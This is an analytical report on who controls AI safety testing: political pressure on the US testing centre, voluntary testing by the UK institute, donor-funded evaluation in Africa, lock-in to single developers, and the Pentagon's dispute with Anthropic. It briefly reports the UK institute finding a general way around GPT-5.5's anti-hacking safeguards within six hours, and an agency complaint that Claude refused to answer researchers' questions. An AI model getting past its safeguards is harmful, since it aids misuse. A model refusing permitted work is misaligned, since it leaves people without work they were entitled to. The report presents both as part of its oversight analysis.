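On October 12 the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to its science adviser and the national cyber director. Its source was a White House official, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. On November 8 the Associated Press, citing two former government officials who spoke on condition of anonymity, reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.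 The White House did not answer specific questions about the request.

The critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry, but neither report shows that the White House changed a finding. Some people quoted by the Associated Press thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

Elected politicians have good reasons to direct a testing agency, because they answer to voters and some test results could help criminals or foreign governments attack American systems. Choosing which risks the agency studies is an ordinary part of governing, but telling it what to conclude is not. Informal reporting may leave no written instructions, which can make the two hard to tell apart.

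Dependence on politicians can distort oversight in different ways from dependence on industry. An agency that needs developers' cooperation might be too gentle with all of them. An agency whose director can be fired at any time might also be too harsh on a company the president dislikes, or keep quiet about a danger that would embarrass the administration. More voluntary access to models would not solve this problem, and neither would a legal right to test every model if politicians could still forbid the agency to publish its findings.

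The UK institute faces the same risk. It is part of the government, and the ministers who fund it could also restrict what it publishes. British ministers have so far had less reason to do so, because they have made the institute a large part of Britain's claim to be a leader in AI security.

### The case for voluntary testing

Developers have reasons to cooperate with a government tester even when the law doesn't require it. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can test for some national-security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. A developer that wants to know whether its model would help someone build a dangerous weapon cannot easily buy that knowledge from a private firm. The tester and the developer therefore depend on each other, though probably not equally.

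Cooperation can also be fast. When Anthropic announced an early version of Mythos in April 2026, the institute published detailed tests of the model's hacking abilities within six days, according to Farrell. Two days later, the government wrote to British business leaders about the risks and what they should do. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* says the institute was the only non-American body with access to the model to judge its safety. A formal demand for access, with time for the company to object or appeal, might have taken months.

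Voluntary testing has also found many faults that developers could fix. By the end of April 2026, the institute had tested more than 30 models and suggested ways to reduce their risks, according to Narayan's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that pre-release tests had found dozens of vulnerabilities. A company may be more willing to show its weaknesses to a partner who helps repair them than to a regulator who might fine it for them.

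These counts of vulnerabilities do not show how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the developers fixed. The institute's experts needed six hours to find a general way around the safeguards against misuse for hacking in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem before release, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version to check. OpenAI had no obligation to delay the release until the institute could do so.

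Voluntary testing would be stronger if developers believed that refusing to cooperate would lead to a law. Narayan tried to create that belief with a warning in August. But developers had already seen the government promise binding rules and then delay them, so they may reasonably have doubted that it would act.

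## Safety capacity built on foreign aid and donated computing

Britain pays for its own AI Security Institute, so all it needs from developers is access to their models. Many poorer countries would also need foreign money, computing power and expertise to test a model at all. Researchers have studied governments that depend on foreign aid for decades, and one of their main worries is that these governments may start answering to donors instead of their own citizens.

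### How aid can change whom a government answers to

Moss, Pettersson and van de Walle (2006), in *An Aid-Institutions Paradox?*, examined how dependence on aid affects state-building in Africa. They argued, as summarised by Jones and Tarp (2015) in *Does foreign aid harm political institutions?*, that a government that needs less revenue from its own population tends to be less accountable to it and has less reason to build effective institutions.

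The argument is that a government that needs taxes has to persuade people and businesses to pay, and they can demand something in return, such as better services or published accounts. Bräutigam and Knack (2004), in *Foreign Aid, Institutions, and Governance in Sub-Saharan Africa*, suggest that this bargaining may have been critical to the development of accountability in Europe. Governments can receive aid, like income from oil or minerals, without bargaining with taxpayers. Ministers still have to explain how they spent the money, but to donors, who replace the public as what Bovens calls the forum.

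Citizens may not know enough about the foreign aid their government receives to ask about it. In Tanzania, donors paid for more than 30 percent of government spending, but the 1996–97 budget left out 70 percent of the money they provided.

Aid can also take skilled people away from government work. Bräutigam and Knack report that senior officials in Ghana each spent as much as 44 weeks a year on donors' supervision visits. In Kenya, a donor's agricultural project hired seven economists away from the civil service by paying $3,000 to $6,000 a month, when the government paid about $250. A donor that set up an AI testing project could do similar damage in a country with only a few qualified researchers.

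But donors can also train auditors, pay civil servants properly and make their money conditional on reform. In *Foreign Aid and Governance*, a survey of the research, Bourguignon and Gunning (2016) conclude that aid may improve institutions when such conditions succeed, but that its unintended effects are typically negative.

### Aid and governance in Africa

Bräutigam and Knack tested the argument on 32 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1982 to 1997. Average aid ranged from 0.3 percent of national income in South Africa to 52.6 percent in Guinea-Bissau. A commercial service that advises foreign investors had rated each country's corruption, bureaucracy and rule of law, and these ratings together gave a score out of 18. The researchers compared changes in this score, allowing for each country's starting point, population growth, economic growth and political violence.

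Countries where aid made up a larger share of national income scored lower, by one point for every 17 percentage points of difference, roughly the gap between Botswana and Zambia. The result was statistically fairly weak, since a link at least this strong would appear by chance about 12 times in 100 if aid had no effect.

The larger problem is that weak states may attract more aid. If a civil war wrecks a country's courts and donors respond with relief money, aid will rise as governance gets worse, even if the aid does no harm. Donors can also create the opposite bias by rewarding governments that improve, which would make aid look better than it is.

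Bräutigam and Knack tried to avoid this problem by predicting each country's aid from characteristics such as its population, initial income, infant mortality and former colonial ruler, then using only the predicted amount to estimate aid's effect. The estimated harm was now larger, with 12 percentage points of aid enough to lower the score by one point, and the result was statistically significant.

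This method works only if those characteristics affect later changes in governance through aid alone. Jones and Tarp consider that a strong assumption for past income, and it seems at least as strong for colonial history, which could affect a country's courts and civil service directly. The characteristics passed the standard statistical checks, but these can easily miss a problem in a sample of 32.

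The estimated harm from aid was about two-thirds as large from 1990 to 1997 as from 1982 to 1990, and it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two periods was also too uncertain to show that aid had become less harmful, although by the later period donors had begun to pay more attention to governance and the end of the Cold War had given them less reason to support corrupt allies.

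In a separate test on 24 countries, each additional percentage point of aid was associated with a fall of about a third of a percentage point in taxes as a share of the economy. This fits the argument about taxpayers, but the data show Sudan's tax share falling from 81 percent to 6.8 percent. The first figure is probably an error, since no ordinary government collects that much in tax, and it can distort the result in a sample this small.

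Later research does not support a general rule that aid harms institutions. Jones and Tarp analyzed data from 1983 to 2010 using several statistical methods, because they thought each had flaws. They found that aid had a small positive effect on political institutions overall. Most of the benefit came from stable aid meant specifically to improve governance. More volatile aid seemed less effective, and aid for other purposes had no clear effect.

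Other studies disagree with one another. Jones and Tarp cite two that found direct harm, one that found less corruption and one, by Knack himself, that found no effect on democracy. Bräutigam and Knack report that Goldsmith, in *Foreign Aid and Statehood in Africa*, found a positive link between aid and political freedom.

Aid donors also funded or employed some of these researchers. Denmark, Finland, Sweden and the United Kingdom helped pay for the research programme behind Jones and Tarp's favourable result. But Knack worked at the World Bank, one of the largest sources of aid, when he and Bräutigam reported that aid did harm.

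Some of the disagreement may arise because a state can become more capable without becoming more accountable. *Aid, Accountability, and Institution-Building in Ethiopia* examines $40 billion of aid from 1991 to 2012. The aid reduced absolute poverty and helped make public institutions more efficient, but those institutions excluded people outside the ruling party's control. A government could similarly use donated computing to run excellent tests of AI systems and then keep the results from its citizens.

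Moss and colleagues thought some kinds of aid, including money for regional or global public goods, would probably avoid the problem. Some AI testing fits this description. If one country discovers that a widely used model helps people make weapons, every country benefits from the finding. A test of whether a welfare system treats Kenyans fairly is closer to an ordinary government service, and a government that relied on donors for it could become less answerable to Kenyans.

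### Donors who choose the work

Donors can influence an organisation by deciding what it works on, even if they never interfere with its conclusions. For example, member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) pay dues, which they can collectively direct to their shared priorities. In the early 2020s, however, dues made up less than a fifth of WHO's funding. Most of the rest was voluntary contributions that governments and foundations had earmarked for particular diseases or programmes.

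Donors to the WHO, for instance, gave far more for polio eradication than for work on heart disease, which kills far more people. Each donor may have had a good reason, since the world was close to eliminating polio and stopping early could have wasted decades of effort. But together their choices largely determined the WHO's priorities, regardless of what its members as a whole would have chosen. In 2022 the members agreed to raise their dues in stages, aiming to cover half of the organisation's base budget.

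The same thing could happen to a safety institute. Suppose an institute has $5 million a year, and donors have earmarked $4 million of it for tests related to biological weapons. If the government then decides that AI-assisted fraud is its most urgent problem, the institute could spend at most $1 million, a fifth of its budget, on fraud.

African governments and foreign donors may well have different priorities. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches and official statements from ten African countries and the African Union, along with national AI strategies. Discussion of risk in these documents centred on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs, and rarely covered the longer-term dangers of very capable systems. Iluobe and Selvan think governments are wrong to neglect those dangers, so a donor that paid for work on them might fill a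 real gap. But a country's voters could not remove the donor if its judgement proved poor.

A funder can affect an assessment's method as well as its subject. The auditing organisation Eticas carried out thirteen assessments of AI systems in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with GIZ, the German development agency. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) acknowledges that Eticas adapted its method to the needs of GIZ's programme and did not use its full audit procedure. The paper calls the results assessments rather than audits, which at least tells readers about the difference.

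### Designing a test and being able to run it

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of control over an AI evaluation. Design authority means deciding what to test and how, including which harms matter, how to score the answers and who writes up the findings. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing, funding, data and model access that the evaluation needs. A research team with full design authority can still be unable to repeat its own test if someone else controls those resources.

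They applied this distinction to 12 evaluation projects concerning Africa between November 2022 and December 2025, which they selected from more than 200 possible sources. Two of the projects criticised or reviewed existing work without running any models. Three researchers judged each project separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

African teams led the design of eight projects, including the six below that ran their own tests:

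| Project | Main resources | Models tested | Who controlled the infrastructure | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbird | Hewlett Foundation grant | Speech-recognition models it trained | The team | High |
| SAfriSenti | University computers and paid cloud services | Existing models it adapted | The team | High |
| Lelapa | Free Microsoft credits | Mainly its own language model | Partly the team | Partial |
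| Uhura | Free OpenAI credits | Models from OpenAI and Anthropic | Others | Partial |
| AfroBench | Free Google and OpenAI credits | Large language models | Others | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Five short-term grants and credit schemes | Large language models | Others | Partial |

Both projects that controlled their infrastructure had high independence, while the four that relied on credits had only partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this link follows partly from their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

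They argue that the cases still add something, since design authority alone never gave a team more than partial independence. But they define partial independence as controlling the design and publication while depending on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw. A team that designed its own tests and ran them on a company's credits would therefore be rated partially independent whatever happened in practice. The study is good evidence of who controlled which resources, but it cannot show that relying on credits changed what anyone found.

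The rating for Sunbird, a Ugandan organisation, also depends on how Adan and colleagues treated philanthropic grants. They counted grants as controlled by the evaluator because the funder could not withdraw the money at will during the grant, whereas they counted credits as partly controlled at best. Treating grants this way is reasonable for a single project, but Sunbird still needs a funder to continue. If they had treated grants like credits, Sunbird would probably have received only a partial rating, leaving SAfriSenti as the only highly independent project.

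Researchers at South African universities built SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 labelled tweets in five languages, without dedicated funding. They used their own computers, bought some cloud services and relied on volunteers to help with the labelling. This suggests that a useful evaluation need not be expensive, although relying on volunteers limited the collection's size.

SAfriSenti and Sunbird worked with models they had trained or could adapt themselves, so they did not have to ask a frontier developer for access. Uhura tested closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which it could reach only through the companies' online services. A grant could have paid for that access, but either company could still have ended it. How independent each team was may therefore have depended as much on which models it used as on who paid it.

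Uhura depended on OpenAI, which supplied free credits and employed several of the project's authors. The team still controlled the design and published its results. But it could see only what went into the models and what came out, which limited how deeply it could investigate them.

Researchers have to reapply to renew their credits under any of the schemes these projects used. The commercial schemes do not disclose their rules on what researchers may publish, so a team with an embarrassing finding cannot easily tell whether publishing it would harm its next application.

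More computing power would not have helped in every case. Hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study that was led from Barcelona and ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card. African clinicians and researchers received credit as co-authors for collecting images, but the paper records no role for them in the design or analysis. To take on that work, they would have needed expertise and a say in the project more than hardware.

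### Kenya and Canada in the joint tests

Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests by an international network of government safety institutes: a pilot in November 2024, an exercise on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. Ten members took part in each of the first two and nine in the third, which gives 29 records, one per member per test. Seven of the pilot's records are nearly empty because the report on it named only its three leaders.

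The table gives the number of exercises in which selected members had each role. Designing means leading an exercise or adding new parts to it.

| Member | Led | Designed | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kenya was the only African member. In the second exercise, its staff judged models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the third, they also created ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and provided the scoring instructions, and nothing in the published reports gives Kenya a right to run the tasks again. Three other members, Australia, France and South Korea, helped design the third exercise without leading it, and all three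 ran models themselves.

Adan and colleagues conclude that national income cannot fully explain who ran the tests. Canada is richer than Kenya but had a similar role. Its staff translated material, judged answers in Cantonese and Farsi, and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. The reports do not mention Canada running a model in any exercise, and unlike Kenya it added no new tasks.

Even so, Canada might have chosen to specialise in languages, knowing that it could run its own tests elsewhere, while Kenya might have had no alternative. The reports do not show whether this was the case, and they may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. Having one institute run every test can also be efficient, because the results are then easier to compare.

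The country best able to notice a mistake may not be able to correct it. In the third exercise, AI models scored the answers and human reviewers checked the scores. The reviewers disagreed with the scores in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the model, and most often for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya had people who could recognise errors in Kiswahili, but Singapore controlled the scoring system.

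Adan and colleagues note that the scoring worked worst in the languages of participants with the least authority, but accept that they cannot show that one caused the other. Their data from the second exercise weaken the pattern, because the automatic scoring was least reliable for Japanese, and Japan had helped lead the exercise and run its own tests. Poor scoring may have more to do with the languages or the scoring model's training than with who was in charge.

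Even the status of Kenya's institute is unclear. Segun, Adams and colleagues wrote in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) that no African state hosted a dedicated AI safety institute. Adan and colleagues count Kenya as having one, with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but found no public record of dedicated computing power. Kenya might have created the institute between the two studies, or the researchers might define the term differently.

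### What would exist without outside help

Supporters of these arrangements can reply that many countries would otherwise have no capacity to test AI. The available evidence strongly supports this reply. Only 26.8 percent of the African states that Segun and colleagues considered had taken any concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. AfroBench used donated credits to cover 64 African languages, more than any earlier benchmark. Without them, its researchers might have had to run a much smaller study or none.

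Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty independent audits and assessments, published over ten years, of AI systems already in use in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Other researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Many countries therefore have to choose between oversight that depends on outside support and almost no oversight.

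Outside funders have sometimes paid for real scrutiny. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned Eticas to audit Robot Laura, a system that predicts when hospital patients in Brazil will get worse. The published audit found gaps in how the system protected patients' data. Canada's International Development Research Centre and a British aid programme also funded Segun and colleagues, who called for an African AI safety institute and more African influence over global rules.

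But being able to carry out an audit does not guarantee that the public will see it. In 2020 Eticas completed an audit of a system that scored 3.9 million children in an unnamed Latin American country for their risk of harm. The audit found that the system in practice detected poverty. The full report never came out, and the public learned of the findings only in 2026, from an anonymised account by Galdon Clavell and Magaard.

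Some auditors argue that a lack of paying customers is a bigger obstacle than a lack of skill, and that expertise will grow if funders demand evaluations and pay for them. These auditors would benefit from that demand. They are probably right that paid work would attract auditors, but many might come from richer countries unless funders also paid to train local ones.

The reply is therefore a good reason to accept outside help, but not to accept every condition attached to it. A donor could provide the same computing power and let the recipient choose the tests, keep the tools and publish the results. Jones and Tarp's finding about stable governance aid suggests that support lasting many years would do more good than a series of short projects, though nobody has tested this for AI oversight.

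### Anthropic, the Gates Foundation and health ministries

In May 2026, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation began a much larger transfer, committing $200 million over four years to programmes in health, education and economic mobility. The largest part is for health in low- and middle-income countries. According to Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters, Anthropic's share will consist of staff support and credits for its Claude models, while the foundation will provide grants, expertise and help designing the programmes. If the two shares are equal and spread evenly over the four years, Anthropic's contribution is worth $25 million a year, two and a half times the budget of the main US testing centre. The real cost to Anthropic is probably lower, as with OpenAI's free credits for METR.

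The partners plan to help health ministries use data to assign staff, manage supplies and detect outbreaks. They will also connect Claude to a system that forecasts the spread of diseases such as malaria and tuberculosis. These services could be valuable, and many of the countries involved could not easily pay for them.

Anthropic will also help create benchmarks and evaluation frameworks that governments can use to understand how well AI performs in health care. In Adan and colleagues' terms, this would give the company some design authority as well as control of the infrastructure. It would help governments decide how to judge a kind of product that it sells. Its experts may know a great deal about testing such systems, but they might unintentionally choose tasks that Claude does well.

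Publishing the benchmarks would reduce this risk, because rivals and critics could examine them and run them on other models. The partners have promised to release some benchmarks and datasets publicly. Janet Zhou, a director at the foundation, told Dastin that this emphasis came partly from governments' fears about sovereignty and about being locked in to one company's technology. If so, the recipients had some influence over the terms.

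The foundation may also have more bargaining power than a single ministry. It had already announced a $50 million agreement with OpenAI in January to support 1,000 African clinics and communities, so it has another developer to turn to. A ministry that has trained its staff on one system may not be able to switch as easily.

The announcement omits most of the terms that would matter for accountability. It does not give the value of the credits or what ministries will pay when the four years end. It also does not specify whether ministries can use a competitor's model in the same programmes or publish unfavourable results about Claude.

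It also does not mention AI regulators, and the partnership's effect on them is unknown. A health ministry that used Claude to plan vaccine deliveries might oppose a safety rule that threatened to interrupt the service, even if Anthropic never asked it to. Its staff might also learn enough about the model's failures to help a regulator write a better rule. Simply comparing countries that joined with those that did not would be a poor way to find out which happened because, as in the studies of foreign aid, the governments with the least capacity of their own would have the most reason to accept help.

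## When a government relies on one developer

Rich governments can also come to depend on a developer by building their own work around its models. If the developer then breaks a rule, punishing it may hurt the government more than the breach did.

### Why a ban can be an empty threat

A threat to suspend or ban a supplier is credible only if losing the supplier would harm the state less than leaving the breach unpunished. Suppose a government runs its intelligence analysis on one developer's model, and the developer skips a legally required safety test. If the government does nothing, it can expect 30 units of future harm (the numbers here are invented), because this developer and its competitors will take the law less seriously. A ban would cause 100 units of harm by leaving analysts without a model for a year. The developer can make the same comparison, so it has little reason to fear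 a ban.

Suppose a second developer sells a slightly worse model, and the government would lose only 15 in quality by using it. Switching would require the government to retrain staff, rewrite software and clear the new model for secret data.

| Situation | Lost service | Switching cost | Total cost of a ban | Cost of ignoring the breach | Credible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 100 | None | 100 | 30 | No |
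| Second supplier, free to switch | 15 | 0 | 15 | 30 | Yes |
| Second supplier, expensive to switch | 15 | 40 | 55 | 30 | No |
| Second supplier already in partial use | 15 | 5 | 20 | 30 | Yes |
| Both suppliers skipped the test | 100 | None | 100 | 60 | No |

A second supplier therefore helps only if the government can move to it. Keeping two systems running makes the threat believable in the fourth row, though it may look wasteful in a normal year. It does not help in the last row, where both developers broke the same rule and the government would have to ban both. This could easily happen in AI, since developers racing each other have similar reasons to cut a test short.

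A government that relies on one developer loses much less by imposing a fine than by imposing a ban. But a very rich developer may treat a small fine as a business expense, and a developer that the government cannot replace may threaten to leave if the fine is large.

The third row shows lock-in, in which a buyer stays with a supplier because switching has become too expensive. Lock-in makes hold-up possible, in which one party exploits a partner who can no longer easily leave. Before the government built anything on the first developer's model, it would have paid at most 15 more for that model than for the competitor's. Now it would pay up to 55 more. The developer could use the difference of 40 to demand more money or a weaker safety rule. Hold-up can also hurt suppliers, for example when one builds a special product for a customer who then demands new terms.

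### Boeing and the aviation regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long regulated Boeing, a company the country would struggle to replace. Boeing is a major defence contractor and the only US maker of large airliners. Its one comparable competitor, Airbus, already has years of orders to fill, so an airline that lost its Boeing deliveries could not quickly buy Airbus aircraft instead.

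The FAA also depends on Boeing to check Boeing's aircraft. US law lets the agency delegate certification tasks, such as approving a test result or a design document, to qualified people outside it. For decades it appointed individual engineers who worked for manufacturers but dealt directly with the FAA. In 2009 Boeing joined a system under which the FAA authorised a unit inside the company instead. Boeing chose the unit's members, who reported to Boeing managers. Around 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, while the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen staff.

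Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

The House of Representatives' transportation committee found in its final report on the MAX, published in September 2020, that Boeing had a strong financial reason to play down MCAS. The company wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required it. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this, but the committee found no evidence that they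 had told the agency.

The committee also obtained a 2016 survey of Boeing employees doing delegated work. Of those who responded, 39 percent said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The FAA's own staff also faced pressure. The committee described two cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts, one about the MAX's rudder cables and the other about lightning protection on the 787.

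Delegation was only part of the problem. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the group of the FAA's own staff that decided how much training MAX pilots needed. Keeping more of the work inside the agency would therefore not have been enough if Boeing still withheld information.

There is still a good case for delegation. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. A manufacturer's engineers also know its design better than any outsider could. In the ten years before the second MAX crash, US passenger airlines had only one passenger death in an accident, and they flew many aircraft certified with delegated work. This record is impressive, but it is stronger evidence about older aircraft than about the MAX,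 which entered service in 2017.

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The law let the FAA approve each member of a company's certification unit and required the agency to assign them FAA advisers. It introduced penalties for managers who interfere with a unit's work and for manufacturers that fail to disclose important safety information. It also restricted the FAA's freedom to delegate decisions about new critical features before checking a company's assumptions about how pilots would react. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had left fewer opportunities for retaliation. But Boeing still influenced members' pay and their chances of being laid off.

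Despite Boeing's importance, the FAA used its strongest measure and grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, though only after most other major aviation authorities had acted. Criminal punishment was milder. In the 2021 agreement, the Justice Department let Boeing avoid a conviction by paying about $2.5 billion. Only a tenth of that was a criminal fine, and most of the rest went to airlines. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. In 2025 the department settled for a new $1.1 billion agreement without a conviction. The judge dismissed the case that November but criticised the agreement as a failure of accountability.

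A conviction could have put Boeing's government contracts at risk unless agencies granted waivers. Federal prosecutors may consider harm to a company's employees, customers and the public when deciding whether to charge it, so Boeing's size was a legitimate consideration. The prosecutors in this case also gave other reasons for settling, including the uncertainty of a trial, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered. The government's reliance on Boeing is clearer in an earlier case. In 2003 the US Air Force suspended three Boeing units from new contracts because Boeing had obtained a competitor's confidential documents, but it granted waivers for some satellite launches during the suspension.

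### How far governments rely on particular developers

The best public evidence of a government relying on one AI developer comes from the US Defense Department. The department began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and Anthropic was the first advanced AI company whose tools the government used for classified work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, later said the department had been "solely reliant on one model". He called this a mistake regardless of the department's dispute with Anthropic, because any supplier might fall behind its competitors (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

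Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which the software company Palantir operates. According to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, military staff used Claude in operations against Iran, and people familiar with its use considered it critical for sorting through large amounts of information.

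Anthropic's Mythos model gave agencies a cyber security reason to keep working with the company after the Pentagon had declared it a security risk. On April 7, 2026, five weeks after that declaration, Anthropic announced a programme to defend software with Mythos. It also offered national security customers substantial free resources. News outlets reported around then that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy the model. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

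Governments have disclosed less about using developers' models to test other models. AI models scored the answers in one joint test by government safety institutes. Separately, METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate OpenAI's own agents. Neither case shows that a government tester is locked in to one company, but an institute that built all its tests around one developer's model would be badly placed to investigate that developer.

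### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms had always prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon still granted the company a security clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on a new platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law did not yet adequately address AI.

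On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department's partners. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

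Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon that relied on them. Hegseth announced the risk label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to their military work. On February 28, the US and Israel attacked Iran, and the Pentagon kept using Claude.

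Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military and seize a veto over its operations. If true, this would be a form of hold-up, because the Pentagon could not quickly replace Claude. But Anthropic was defending existing terms, and the Pentagon was demanding new ones. The Pentagon's request was reasonable, since it was negotiating a new use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, whereas a company trying to exploit lock-in would have made leaving harder.

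The case for the Pentagon is that elected leaders, not companies, should decide how a country fights. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential technology. A commander could reasonably worry about a model that might refuse a task in battle. That concern supports choosing another supplier, which Anthropic accepted the Pentagon was free to do, but it is a much weaker reason to tell an aircraft manufacturer not to use Claude for accounting.

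The wider ban also threatened Anthropic far more than losing the contract did. Anthropic feared the ban would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, whereas the Pentagon's agreement could have brought in $200 million over two years. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. The government could therefore put great pressure on Anthropic even while government staff relied on Claude. This was an extreme case of the mutual dependence that Casciaro and Piskorski described.

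The Pentagon found it hard to stop using Claude. Michael said on September 10 that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models, and that Maven had moved months earlier. But the BBC's sources said the department was still using Claude for intelligence and military operations as late as October, more than a month after the six months had run out. The Pentagon announced in October that it had stopped, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* also reports. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed such tools are not "plug and play".

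Replacing Claude with several models should reduce the Pentagon's dependence on any one company. It may also make developers less able to insist on safety terms. In February, Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the concerns it had. A government that can easily change suppliers has more power to punish a developer, whether for breaking a safety rule or for having safety rules of its own.

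### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Both cases concerned the same conduct but ended differently.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date of main ruling | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Law behind the label | A military procurement law of 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
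| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government violate Anthropic's constitutional rights? | Yes | No |
| Outcome | Label and wider ban unlawful | Label lawful |

The California judge, Rita Lin, had already suspended the measures in March. In August she ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that it had no legal authority to make contractors boycott the company. She pointed out that the day after Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a danger, the Pentagon's negotiator had emailed Amodei to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

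Lin also thought the government's continued interest in Mythos was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. That interest could instead reflect dependence, since an agency might distrust a supplier and still have no equally good replacement. But dependence does not explain why the Pentagon had recorded no such concern before the dispute became public, or why it wanted a new contract.

The Washington court was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April, it refused to suspend the label because it considered a fairly contained financial risk to one company less serious than having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

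In September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns a supplier's actions, not its motives. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included an agency's complaint that Claude had refused to answer its researchers' questions. Lin had examined what appears to be the same incident. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

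The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter a model already running on military systems. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority found it enough that the company trained Claude and could in theory supply altered updates. Every developer trains its own models, and most train them to refuse some requests. Although the court ruled only on Anthropic, the same reasoning could apply to a competitor whose safety training the Pentagon objected to.

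The Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using Anthropic's products. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on November 18. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not announced a decision by November 20.

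### Export controls and an unpublished framework

The government had power over Anthropic as a regulator as well as a customer. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners' use of Fable 5, the version available to the public. The models returned on July 1.

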